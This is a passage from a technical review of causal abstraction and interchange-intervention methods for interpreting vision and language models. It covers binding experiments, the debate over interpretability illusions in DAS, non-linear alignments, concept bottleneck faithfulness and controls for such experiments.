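This is steering rather than an interchange test, like adding the "same" direction in CLIP, because no source image supplies a value for the index. It also counts as a success only when the answer becomes correct, whereas a swap should often produce a specific wrong answer.

It is also unclear why the edit works. As written, the formula adds the same vector to every token, so it doesn't move the tokens on the left further from those on the right. Directions learned from horizontal questions also corrected 33% of Qwen2-VL-2B's vertical failures, almost as many as the vertical directions did (35%), even though the horizontal probe distinguished above from below with only 60% accuracy. Cui and colleagues suggest that both axes share a code for "first" and "second". The edit might also make the model pay more attention to position in general, or less to the order of the answer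 options.

A photograph and its mirror image would allow something closer to a real swap. One could copy the strips as with the drawings and check whether the model exchanges the two objects in its answer.

### Objects that share features

If a model finds objects by their position, a slightly wrong position index should lead it to a neighbouring object. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in images with many objects of the same kind. When a model gave an object the wrong attribute and the attribute's source could be identified, the source was usually an adjacent object. Cropping out the competing objects reduced these errors in some models, but others did worse without the surrounding context.

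Binding also gets harder when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues compared images of four objects that each had a different colour and shape to images of the four combinations of two colours and two shapes, and made the equivalent comparison with nine objects. The index was less clear in the images with shared features, both at the words for the objects already described and at the last token. They then replaced the output of the ID selection heads with the average output for the missing object's position, taken from images with distinct features.

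| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, index replaced | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Assouel and colleagues take this as causal evidence that binding errors come from failures of the index. Such failures probably cause some of the errors, but three of the four models made up less than a third of the difference even when the experimenters replaced the index with the right one for each image. Either the replacement was too weak, or many errors happen later, when the model retrieves the features.

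How these models represent objects may explain the confusion. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's representations of 16 coloured letters. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had more similar representations than letters that shared neither. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the one expected if the model represents colour and shape separately, and at 0.63 with the one expected if each combination has its own code. When the model searched for one target, such as a green T, its attention went mostly to distractors with the target's colour or shape.

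The same structure that makes a clean colour swap possible also means that the vectors for a red T and a green T always overlap. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, found that overlap between concept vectors correlates with errors across three models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They confirmed by steering that the vectors affect what the models report, for instance by making a model describe a red flower as blue, but they did not establish that overlap causes the errors.

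Looking at one object at a time avoids some of this interference. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write the coordinates of each object before answering. After training on images with up to 10 objects, it could count 11 to 15 objects, while the accuracy of a version trained to answer directly fell to 0% on the larger counts. In the search task, the model trained to write coordinates also paid much less attention to the distractors.

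One experiment used Molmo-7B, a model that its developers had already trained to point, and swapped attention maps within a single run. When the map for one object was replaced with the map for a later object, Molmo wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. A concept model with one variable, "current object", predicts this. It also predicts that copying an earlier object's map into a later step would make Molmo go back and repeat the objects after it. Instead, Molmo carried on with the objects it hadn't yet counted, so the concept model needs another variable that records which objects Molmo has already covered.

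## Whether an alignment can succeed when the concept model is wrong

The copied part of the network may not carry the concept model's variable, even if swaps produce the answer that the model predicts on every tested pair.

### Directions that the network doesn't use

A swap along one direction can change the answer only if the two images differ along that direction and changing it affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a learned direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources. It can mix a disconnected direction, which tracks the concept but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but hardly varies across ordinary inputs.

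They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units. To put it in visual terms, suppose a network must tell circles from squares, and all circles in its training images are red and all squares blue:

```
h1 = 1 for a circle, 0 for a square
h2 = 0 for every image
h3 = 1 for red, 0 for blue
output = 0 h1 + 2 h2 + 1 h3      ("circle" if above 0.5)
```

The network classifies every training image correctly using colour alone. It encodes shape in h1, but its output does not depend on h1, so a concept model in which shape determines the answer is wrong about this network.

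Now take the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between h1 and h2, and copy it from a blue circle into a blue square:

```
blue square (base)      h = (0, 0, 0)        output 0    "square"
blue circle (source)    h = (1, 0, 0)        output 0    "square"
swap along v            h = (0.5, 0.5, 0)    output 1    "circle"
```

The two runs differ only in h1, but the swap spreads this difference over h1 and h2, and h2 changes the output. The swap changes the answer to "circle", as the shape model predicts, although neither run gives that answer by itself. Replacing h1 and h2 completely would not change the answer, because h2 is 0 in both runs.

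There are 16 ordered pairs of red and blue circles and squares, and the network's output after the swap matches the shape model's on 12 of them. In the other four, the network gets the base image wrong. An experimenter who discards such pairs, as many do, would therefore get an IIA of 100% for a false concept model.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model that can finish a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They used DAS to search layer 8 for a direction that records which name comes first. The table shows the percentage of the gap between the two names' raw scores that was removed by the swap. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name after the swap.

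| What the swap replaces | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at the site | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect. The MLPs in ViT-Base have the same sizes, so the problem could also arise in vision.

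Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer, since everything the model computes for a token has to pass through it. This protection is weaker when an experimenter swaps only an object's patches in a vision transformer, because information about the object can also travel through other tokens.

### What each side grants

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test in the table's second row can reject a good direction. In the original toy network, h1 and h3 always have the same value, and h3 is the unit that carries the signal. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the h3 direction that can't affect the output, only 20% of the swap's effect remained.

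This figure depends on whether the trimmed direction is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues left it shorter. By the same calculation, the misleading direction v keeps 40% of its effect, so the test would favour the wrong direction. If both trimmed directions are rescaled, as in an ordinary swap, both keep their full effect. Neither version identifies the better direction, because h1 and h3 never differ. With a blue square and a blue circle, which differ only in shape, the trimmed and rescaled v has no effect, and the test works. Image pairs that vary shape and colour separately are therefore important here too.

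Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activity will normally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that mixed directions are simply facts about its geometry. The toy network, for instance, can be described as computing x − x + x, where a swap along v changes only one of the three copies. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it implausible that so many MLP layers contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly. This disagreement matters little for testing a concept model. Even if a network contains two shape signals that always cancel, they don't affect its answers, so the network still isn't using shape.

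The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the 46.7% figure makes it look, because that swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. They note that a swap can remove half the gap in scores between the right and wrong answers just by lowering the probability of the right answer from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal and that three components with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer.

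In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair will overfit. Such a direction also fits a trivial concept model that returns the source's answer.

The two groups agree on several points. Makelov and colleagues accept that DAS can find real variables, such as their residual-stream direction, which has an IIA of 74.8%. Wu and colleagues reproduced the contrast between the two sites, with about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and agree that mixed directions will be common in MLPs. Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also co-authored the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper published in 2024.

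### Alignments that can be any function

DAS restricts the alignment to a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function φ. A swap then applies φ to both runs, exchanges some coordinates, and applies the inverse of φ. They prove that, with no limit on φ, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

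- The set of possible inputs is countable. Digital images of a fixed size satisfy this, since each pixel has finitely many values.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activity.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activity that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each concept variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
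- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. One example uses the network that gives each object a single code for its shape and colour, and the graph that compares shapes and colours separately. The base shows a red circle and a red square, and the source shows a blue square and a green circle.

1. Only countably many states can occur in a layer, but there are uncountably many real numbers. φ can therefore relabel the states so that every coordinate acts as a serial number for the entire state.
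2. One coordinate becomes shape_1. Its serial number identifies the image, which determines the shape of the first object. A spare coordinate keeps the base's serial number.
3. After the swap, shape_1 has the source's serial number and the other coordinates have the base's. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the inverse of φ can send it anywhere. It sends it to an activity for which the rest of the network answers "same", as the graph predicts.
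4. Each answer has uncountably many suitable activities, so φ never needs to use one twice and stays invertible. The same construction then works for the next layer.

In effect, φ is a lookup table of the concept model's answers, so the graph fits even though this network never compares shapes separately from colours.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such alignments can be learned in practice, using reversible neural networks as φ. They first repeated Geiger and colleagues' experiment with two pairs of objects. When φ was a rotation, the IIA for the model that compares each pair fell sharply in the third layer. When φ was non-linear, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the method no longer showed where the network kept the relation. On an untrained network, the most complex alignment reached an IIA over 80%.

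They then tested Pythia language models on the task with two names. The concept model had one variable, which recorded the order in which the names repeat. Non-linear alignments reached about 100% in untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the largest model, an eight-layer alignment was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A rotation's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

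The theorem doesn't cover the untrained networks, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A network that doesn't solve the task can't reach perfect agreement, because when the base and source are the same image, φ and its inverse cancel out and the network makes its usual errors. When the images differ, though, a trained φ can supply the computation that the network lacks. A high IIA together with poor ordinary accuracy may therefore mean that φ is doing part of the computation attributed to the network.

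Restricting the alignment to a rotation avoids the theorem, but it could miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to choose how complex an alignment may be. The vision experiments in the earlier sections used rotations, fixed directions or whole vectors, so the theorem doesn't undermine them directly. Rotations can still give misleading results, though, since DAS can also raise the IIA in very wide untrained networks.

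### Which alignments should count

In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted alignments and are willing to permit every alignment. An experimenter can use even a strange alignment to control the network in terms of the concept model. But they don't think all implementations give good explanations, because a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs, in new versions of the task and after further training.

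Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. It computes the answer from all four objects in one step, and also records whether the first pair matches but never uses this record. A suitable translation still turns the circuit into the concept model, which compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. However, changing the stored record has no effect, so an experimenter who wants to change the first pair's relation has to rewrite a function inside the circuit. Geiger and colleagues suggest that alignments so different from how a system works are unlikely to help with new inputs.

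One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this view. The non-linear alignment had a low IIA when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. But the same kind of alignment worked on new examples with familiar names, even in untrained models. An alignment should therefore be tested on new pairs that also contain new concept values.

Geiger and colleagues also say that the required mappings were strikingly difficult to find, even with reversible networks. In the equality experiment, this fits only one of the three concept models, the one that copies the identity of the first object. Its alignment stayed near 50%, while the alignments for the other two were nearly perfect.

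The reply gives experimenters a useful standard, but it doesn't fully resolve the dilemma. It doesn't specify how different the new inputs have to be, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right class of alignments to vary between systems and tasks. It also means that a perfect IIA doesn't show by itself how a network works. By this standard, the colour and shape subspaces that Lepori and colleagues found still need testing on colours and shapes not used in the search.

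### Concept models with the same predictions

Even with a correct alignment, IIA can fail to distinguish between several concept models, because it compares only final answers. For example, the graph for the same-different task and the rival model both start from each object's shape and colour, but the rival computes only the total number of properties that differ.

Suppose the base shows a red circle and a red square, and the source shows a blue square and a green square. The right answer for both is "different".

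| Variable swapped | Graph | Mismatch model |
|---|---|---|
| shape_1 | "same" | "same" |
| colour_1 | "different" | "different" |
| same_shape | "same" | no such variable |
| mismatch | no such variable | "different" |

Swapping the objects' properties can't distinguish the two models, even if someone tests all four billion ordered pairs. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to find a site for same_shape, where copying from the source changes the answer to "same".

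Success there could still be misleading. If the site holds both objects' shapes, the swap gives the base input two red squares, for which the mismatch model also predicts "same". A second search inside the subspace, like the one Geiger and colleagues used to look for single words, could show whether the subspace holds a particular shape.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (November 2026) uses the fact that IIA needs only the concept model's answers. Instead of writing a complete concept model, the researcher lists the answers a variable can produce and gives a rule for which answer should follow a swap. For a variable such as "position of the right option", the list contains the option labels in order, and the rule is that the base takes the source's position. The method measures the probability the unmodified model gives each listed answer, then learns a small linear subspace that produces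 the probabilities required by the rule when swapped.

This works even when nobody can write down a short algorithm for the task. On school science questions, the swap made Gemma-2 follow the source's choice in 94.8% of 589 new pairs. When the model had got the source question wrong, the swap still transferred its choice in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. All the tests used language models.

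These results show that a swap can succeed without any hypothesis about how the model reaches its choice. The paper acknowledges that a working subspace need not be unique and may act through an unrelated route. The method would also save less work in the same-different task, because the right answer after copying a shape depends on the other object and both colours. The rule would therefore have to contain most of the concept model's predictions.

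### Controls for vision experiments

The following controls address these problems. The last one uses the third image recommended earlier for checking each pair.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Repeats the whole search with random weights | The search can force the predicted answers in almost any network |
| Wrong object | Copies from the other object in the source image | The site describes the whole source image, or the swap favours one answer |
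| Unseen concept values | Keeps some shapes and colours out of the search and tests on them | The alignment has memorised particular values |
| Limited dimension | Tries smaller subspaces and compares them with a swap of the whole site | The subspace carries other properties or relies on a dormant direction |
| Rival concept models | Scores other models, including a nonsensical one | The swaps can't separate the models, or the search can fit anything |
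| Real target image | Shows the network the image that the swap is meant to imitate | The swap changes the answer in a way that a real change to the image does not |

The untrained network should have the same architecture as the trained one, and its alignment should be trained with the same number of pairs and steps. This matters for a ViT-Base because it has 768 coordinates per patch to encode only 256 possible objects in the same-different task. Lepori and colleagues' scores for the wrong object stayed at or below chance, as they should.

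A test on unseen values should use colours that the network has learned to process but that the search leaves out. Otherwise, a failure may only show that the network can't process them. Even if it can, a failure is ambiguous, because a subspace learned from 12 colours may lack a dimension that the network uses for the other four.

The number of concept values gives a rough limit on the subspace's dimension. The average vectors of 16 colours differ along at most 15 dimensions, so a much larger colour subspace probably carries something else too. A random subspace of the same size is a useful baseline. For the position of the right option, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports a score of 33% for random subspaces in every model, while learned subspaces averaged 71% to 80%. If copying a small subspace from the source changes the answer but copying the whole site doesn't, one possible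 reason is a dormant direction. Copying the whole site may also bring in other properties that cancel the effect, so for this comparison the source should match the base in everything except the tested concept.

A nonsensical rival concept model could keep the real shapes but shuffle their labels, so that copying a square should have the effect of copying a star. If DAS scores as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones, the original score is not evidence for a shape variable.

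Real target images are easy to make for drawn scenes. In the example with three hidden units, the network outputs "circle" after the swap but "square" for a real image of a blue circle. In a larger network, the swap and the real image may produce the same answer for different reasons, so comparing activity in later layers is also useful. If the swap puts those layers into a state unlike any that real images produce, the matching answer is weak evidence for the concept model.

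## What is lost when a network is reduced to human concepts

A concept model with a handful of variables can't contain everything in a network with millions of numbers, even if every control succeeds. Much of the missing detail makes no difference to the answer, and dropping it is the point of an abstraction. The losses that matter are those that affect what the network does:

- Merging: the concept model gives one name to internal states that affect the output differently.
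- Omission: the network uses a feature that has no name, so the concept model leaves it out.
- Coarse scoring: the score counts only the top answer, while the probabilities behind it shift.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment amounts to removing some variables, combining others into groups, and then merging some of the groups' values. Combining variables keeps all their values, so information is lost only when variables are removed or values are merged.

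Some distinctions can be merged without loss. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird pecks at targets of any shade of red. Calling crimson the cause would be misleading, because the bird would peck at scarlet too. Merging crimson and scarlet into "red" loses no information about what causes the pecking, because both shades have the same effect.

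### One word for two kinds of stripes

Suppose a concept model contains the variable "striped", and an experimenter copies this property into photographs of plain animals. If the source image has wide stripes, the network then gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9. If it has narrow stripes, the probability is 0.3. The average effect of setting "striped" depends on how common each kind is among the source images:

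```
80% wide, 20% narrow:   0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
20% wide, 80% narrow:   0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42
```

If the probability of "zebra" was 0.5 before the swap, stripes raise it by 0.28 with the first set of images and lower it by 0.08 with the second. Two experimenters could therefore study the same network and disagree about whether stripes count for or against "zebra". The effect is zero when a third of the source images have wide stripes.

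Interchange intervention accuracy also changes with the mixture. Suppose the network answers "zebra" whenever its probability for "zebra" is above 0.5, and the concept model predicts "zebra" after every such swap. The accuracy is then 80% with the first set and 20% with the second.

Now suppose narrow stripes give a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.3. The two kinds of stripes still have clearly different effects, but coarse scoring loses this difference because the score is 100% with either set.

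Splitting "striped" into "wide stripes" and "narrow stripes" would solve the problem in this example. But the network may also treat some wide stripes differently from others, and if we keep splitting concepts, the description eventually becomes as complicated as the network.

A merge can also look harmless until someone makes a swap. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

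```
y1     = x1 - x2 if positive, else 0
y2     = x2 - x1 if positive, else 0
y3     = x1 + x2
output = (y1 + y2 + y3) / 2
```

They reduce y1 and y2 to one yes-or-no variable, "the first number is larger", which selects the number to output. The resulting concept model is right for every pair of numbers, and they present it as an exact abstraction, but it is exact only if experimenters change nothing but the inputs. With 2 and 5 as the base and 3 and 2 as the source, swapping in the source's yes-or-no value makes the concept model select the base's first number and output 2. In the network, the same swap sets y1 to 1 and y2 to 0, so the output is (1 + 0 + 7) / 2 = 4. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference between the two numbers, which the yes-or-no variable leaves out.

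### Features without a name

Omitting a feature the network uses causes a similar problem. Bjøru and colleagues divide an image into named concepts and everything else. If the network responds to something outside the named concepts, such as a texture that people hardly notice, it can give different answers for two images with identical concepts. The concept model can predict only one of those answers. Excluding images the network gets wrong can hide this loss, since the unnamed texture may have caused those mistakes.

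Bjøru and colleagues also point out that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it matches what they expected. This makes it tempting to choose familiar concepts and stop looking for others once they seem to work.

### Grouping images by their effect

One way to avoid merging unlike cases is to group images by their effects instead of by words. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) studies how an image affects the behaviour of a person, an animal, a neuron or a machine. Two images belong to the same group if showing either one makes the behaviour equally likely. The visual cause is the variable whose value is the image's group.

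The definition depends on the difference between showing an image and merely observing one. In their main example, an image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar or both. The horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. A hidden coin toss also makes it more likely and, separately, puts a vertical bar in the image. The vertical bar therefore predicts the behaviour without causing it. With some invented probabilities:

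| Image | Probability of the behaviour when the image occurs naturally | Probability when an experimenter makes the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Drawing a vertical bar doesn't change the coin, so the experimenter's images occur equally often with heads and tails. The probability without a horizontal bar is (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25, and with one it is (0.50 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.65. The images fall into four groups by observed probability, but only two by causal effect.

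In this table, each group with the same effect consists of whole observational groups. Chalupka and colleagues proved in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that this is almost always true. An exception would occur if the natural probabilities were 0.10, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would then be in the same observational group, but their effects would be 0.30 and 0.70. Every such exception requires the probabilities to satisfy an extra polynomial equation, whose solutions have zero volume among all the possible probabilities, just as a line has zero area.

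The theorem lets an experimenter test one image from each observational group and apply the result to the whole group, instead of testing every image. But it assumes exact probabilities. With limited data, an experimenter can't tell 0.50 from 0.49, so a near coincidence can cause the same mistake as an exact one.

Chalupka and colleagues trained a small neural network on images of bars and random noise to predict the behaviour each image causes. They then used the network to find the smallest edit to an image that should change that behaviour. At first, nearly 40% of the edits failed to change it. They added the edited images, labelled with the behaviour they actually caused, to the training data and repeated the process. After 20 rounds, about 6% of the edits failed, and the edits changed the horizontal bar but left the vertical one unchanged.

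In a second experiment, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether an image contained a particular handwritten digit. The edits again became more successful with training, but also larger, because turning one digit into another means changing whole strokes.

For an image classifier, this approach groups images without merging any that have different effects, but the groups may not match human concepts. When an experimenter feeds images directly to a network, no hidden variable affects the answer, so the observational and causal groups are the same. Grouping images by their top label only reproduces the labels, which doesn't explain anything. Grouping them by exact probabilities would put almost every photograph in its own group. A useful concept has to lie between these extremes and will usually merge images with somewhat different effects.

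### Worst-case and average error

If some loss is unavoidable, approximate abstraction can measure it. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) proposes using the largest error, and Geiger and colleagues also allow an average.

One example is a model that rounds two numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. For 37 + 25, it adds 30 + 20 and gets 50, while the true sum, 62, rounds down to 60. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, and zero otherwise. The average error is therefore 4.5, and the worst is 10.

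The choice also affects which concept model looks best. Suppose a concept model must assign a single probability of "zebra" to all striped images, and 80% of them have wide stripes:

| Predicted probability | Error for wide stripes | Error for narrow stripes | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The average favours the model that is right about the common kind and badly wrong about the rare one, while the worst case favours the model that is moderately wrong about both. Someone who wants to describe typical behaviour might prefer 0.9, and someone who wants a safety guarantee might prefer 0.6.

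*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) treats causal abstraction as a trade-off between how well two models agree and how much information the simpler one loses. It proposes four measures for different purposes and shows that choosing a different measure can lead to a different abstraction.

### When a concept has no single effect

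The standard definitions of exact abstraction require any two internal states with the same name, such as "striped", to have the same effect on everything downstream. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls this the abstract invariance condition. If it fails, "the effect of setting the variable to striped" doesn't refer to any one quantity, which is a more serious problem for exact abstraction than a large error.

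Their medical example is total cholesterol, the sum of HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it. Raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease unless we specify which kind goes up.

One repair, called a projected abstraction, treats the lost detail as a hidden random variable. Setting "striped" then means drawing a kind of stripe at random, in the proportions in which the kinds normally occur under the same circumstances, so the effect is a well-defined average over those kinds.

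Xia and Bareinboim illustrate this with two cheap insurance plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one and 10% of the time under the other. At one company, 80% of customers on cheap plans have the better one, and at another company 20% do. Setting the plan to "cheap" therefore gives a success rate of 74% at the first company and 26% at the second. If the companies had equal numbers of customers, as in the paper's original set-up, the overall rate would be 50%. The paper gets 59.6% because a later step changes the companies' shares of customers to 70% and 30%, so the overall result also depends heavily on the mixture.

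The repair also changes the graph. In the detailed model, the company affects a claim only through the plan. Once the two cheap plans share a name, the company also indicates which one a customer probably has, so the simplified model needs a direct arrow from the company to the claim. Similarly, if safari photographs mostly contained wide stripes and fashion photographs mostly narrow ones, the concept model would need an arrow from the type of photograph to the answer, even if the network responded only to the stripes. An arrow in a projected abstraction can therefore represent missing information instead of a step in the network's computation.

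Xia and Bareinboim tested the extra arrow with coloured handwritten digits. They reduced each image to "light" or "dark" and estimated how its shade affects a colour label, given the digit. The simplified model's error shrank with more data when it included the extra arrow, but without the arrow it couldn't learn the right answer. A model that used the full images also improved with more data, but its errors were larger than those of the simplified model with the arrow because it had to learn from many more numbers.

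In a second experiment, a digit's colour normally depended on its value, so that zeros were red and fives were cyan. The models had to generate three kinds of image: ordinary zeros, which are red; digits set to zero by intervention, which come in all colours; and fives as they would have looked had they been zeros, which are cyan. An earlier method could do this when it summarised each image with 16 numbers, but failed when it used a single bit. Projected abstractions succeeded even with a single bit.

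One bit can't describe an image, so a projected abstraction fills in the missing detail by sampling something plausible. This gets the overall distribution right but doesn't recover the details of any particular image. That limits the method's use for testing a concept model, because it predicts only the probability of each answer for a single swap, while interchange intervention accuracy requires a definite answer. The experiments also study how images are produced and make no swaps inside a trained classifier.

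### Accurate answers from meaningless concepts

Other researchers build the concepts into the classifier. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model freezes a trained network and turns its internal activity into scores for concepts such as "yellow belly". A new classifier then chooses the class from these scores alone. Even if it is as accurate as the original network, the concepts may not have captured everything important.

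*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that a concept bottleneck can be accurate even when its concepts mean nothing. The researchers replaced the concepts with random directions. As they added more directions, accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-100 approached that of the original network. Bottlenecks of the same size with real concepts did only slightly better.

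A classifier that uses only the scores of named concepts can be highly accurate even when those concepts leave out features the network uses, because the scores can still carry information about the missing features. Suppose the network's activity consists of two numbers, a and b, and the two "concepts" are a + b and a − b. Neither has a meaning, but a classifier can recover a and b from them and then work as before. The same is possible for a large network if there are enough directions.

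Schmalwasser and colleagues instead call a concept score faithful if it matches the true concept as closely as possible on the task's images. They measured this on drawn objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They also replaced the trained classifier, which could compensate for bad scores, with one that uses the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. With 36 classes, guessing gives about 3% accuracy.

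| How the model learned its concepts | Correct concepts | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images labelled with CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images labelled with Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

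The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, even where the concept scores were poor. Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancelled out in training, but consistent errors, such as labelling every patch of water as a boat, don't cancel out.

In the last row, 85% of concepts are correct but almost no classes are. Most concepts are probably absent from any one image, so a detector that keeps outputting "absent" is usually right about individual concepts but still can't identify the object. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that Grounding DINO, an object detector trained on natural images, often failed to detect concepts in these drawings.

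### Removing concepts from CLIP's score

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* comes closer to measuring what a concept vocabulary leaves out. Its method rebuilds CLIP's score for how well an image matches a label as a sum with one term per concept, so we can compare the rebuilt predictions with the originals.

Using 4,751 concepts, the rebuilt version chose the same label as CLIP for 92.9% of images in ImageNet-100, a set with 100 classes. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, it agreed for only 72.4%. Agreement on ImageNet-100 rose from 69% with 250 concepts to 89% with 1,000 and 92.6% with 3,000, but barely increased after that, so adding more concepts of the same kind would probably not close the gap.

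Much of this difference doesn't show up in accuracy. On the full ImageNet, the rebuilt version's combined accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar classes was 48.1%, only about five points below CLIP's 53.0%, but more than a quarter of the answers had changed.

The loss looks even smaller when the paper compares probabilities. The average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, was only 0.00008. But the formula converts raw similarity scores into probabilities without enlarging the differences between them, so all 1,000 classes probably get almost the same probability, and a tiny shift can change the top answer. In the example with stripes, a large shift left the top answer unchanged, so it's worth reporting both the size of the shift and whether the top answer changes.

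The paper also tests whether removing concepts from the sum changes the predicted label. Across 5,000 ImageNet-100 images, removing the ten largest terms changed 16.9% of predictions, compared with 1.4% for ten random terms. The paper concludes that CLIP causally uses these concepts to make decisions.

I don't think the experiment supports this conclusion. The ten largest terms in a sum always add up to at least as much as any other ten, so removing them must reduce the score at least as much. The experiment also removes the terms from the rebuilt score, after CLIP has finished processing the image, so it shows which terms matter in the explanation but not whether CLIP computes anything that corresponds to them. Even without its ten strongest concepts, the rebuilt version kept its answer for 83.1% of images, so a list of ten concepts leaves out a lot of what supports the answer.

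The names may not fit the directions very well either. When the method was trained only to reproduce CLIP's answers, it matched CLIP's combined accuracy of 69.3% on ImageNet-100, but its directions drifted away from the concepts they were named after. Adding a loss that keeps the directions close to their names lowered accuracy to 68.2%. Even then, the average similarity between a direction and the original CLIP direction for its name was 0.65, lower than the 0.69 average between CLIP's original directions for two different concepts. The explanations can also include concepts that aren't in the picture, such as "a hammock" for an image of the sea.

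None of these measurements is the same as interchange intervention accuracy:

| Measurement | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter compares |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Nothing | Concept scores and true concepts |
| Accuracy with the correct rule | The final classifier | Predicted and true classes |
| Agreement with CLIP | Nothing | The rebuilt answers and CLIP's answers |
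| Concept removal | Terms in the rebuilt score | The rebuilt answers before and after |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Part of the network's internal state | The network's answer and the concept model's prediction |

A network could do well on the first four and badly on the last, because accurate concept scores in its final layer don't show how it reached the answer.

### Explaining every image or only some

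So far we have assumed that one concept model has to describe the network on every image. A network may also work in different ways on different images. Suppose a concept model is exactly right for 60% of them. Swaps between two of these images always succeed, and all other swaps succeed half the time. Then 36% of the pairs are reliable, and the overall score is

```
0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68
```

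A concept model could score 68% by describing the network perfectly on 60% of the images and poorly on the rest, or by being equally unreliable on every image. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, although the first model would be much more useful.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for such subsets in language models. It took 1,000 examples and connected each pair for which swaps in both directions gave the predicted answers. It then searched for the largest group in which every pair was connected. Within such a group, the concept model passes every tested swap.

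A large group is unlikely to arise by chance. If each swap succeeded independently half the time, two examples would have a one-quarter chance of being connected, and the largest group among 1,000 examples would usually have only eight or nine members. But a group could also be large because none of its swaps should change the answer, so it needs to be checked for ineffective swaps like any other test.

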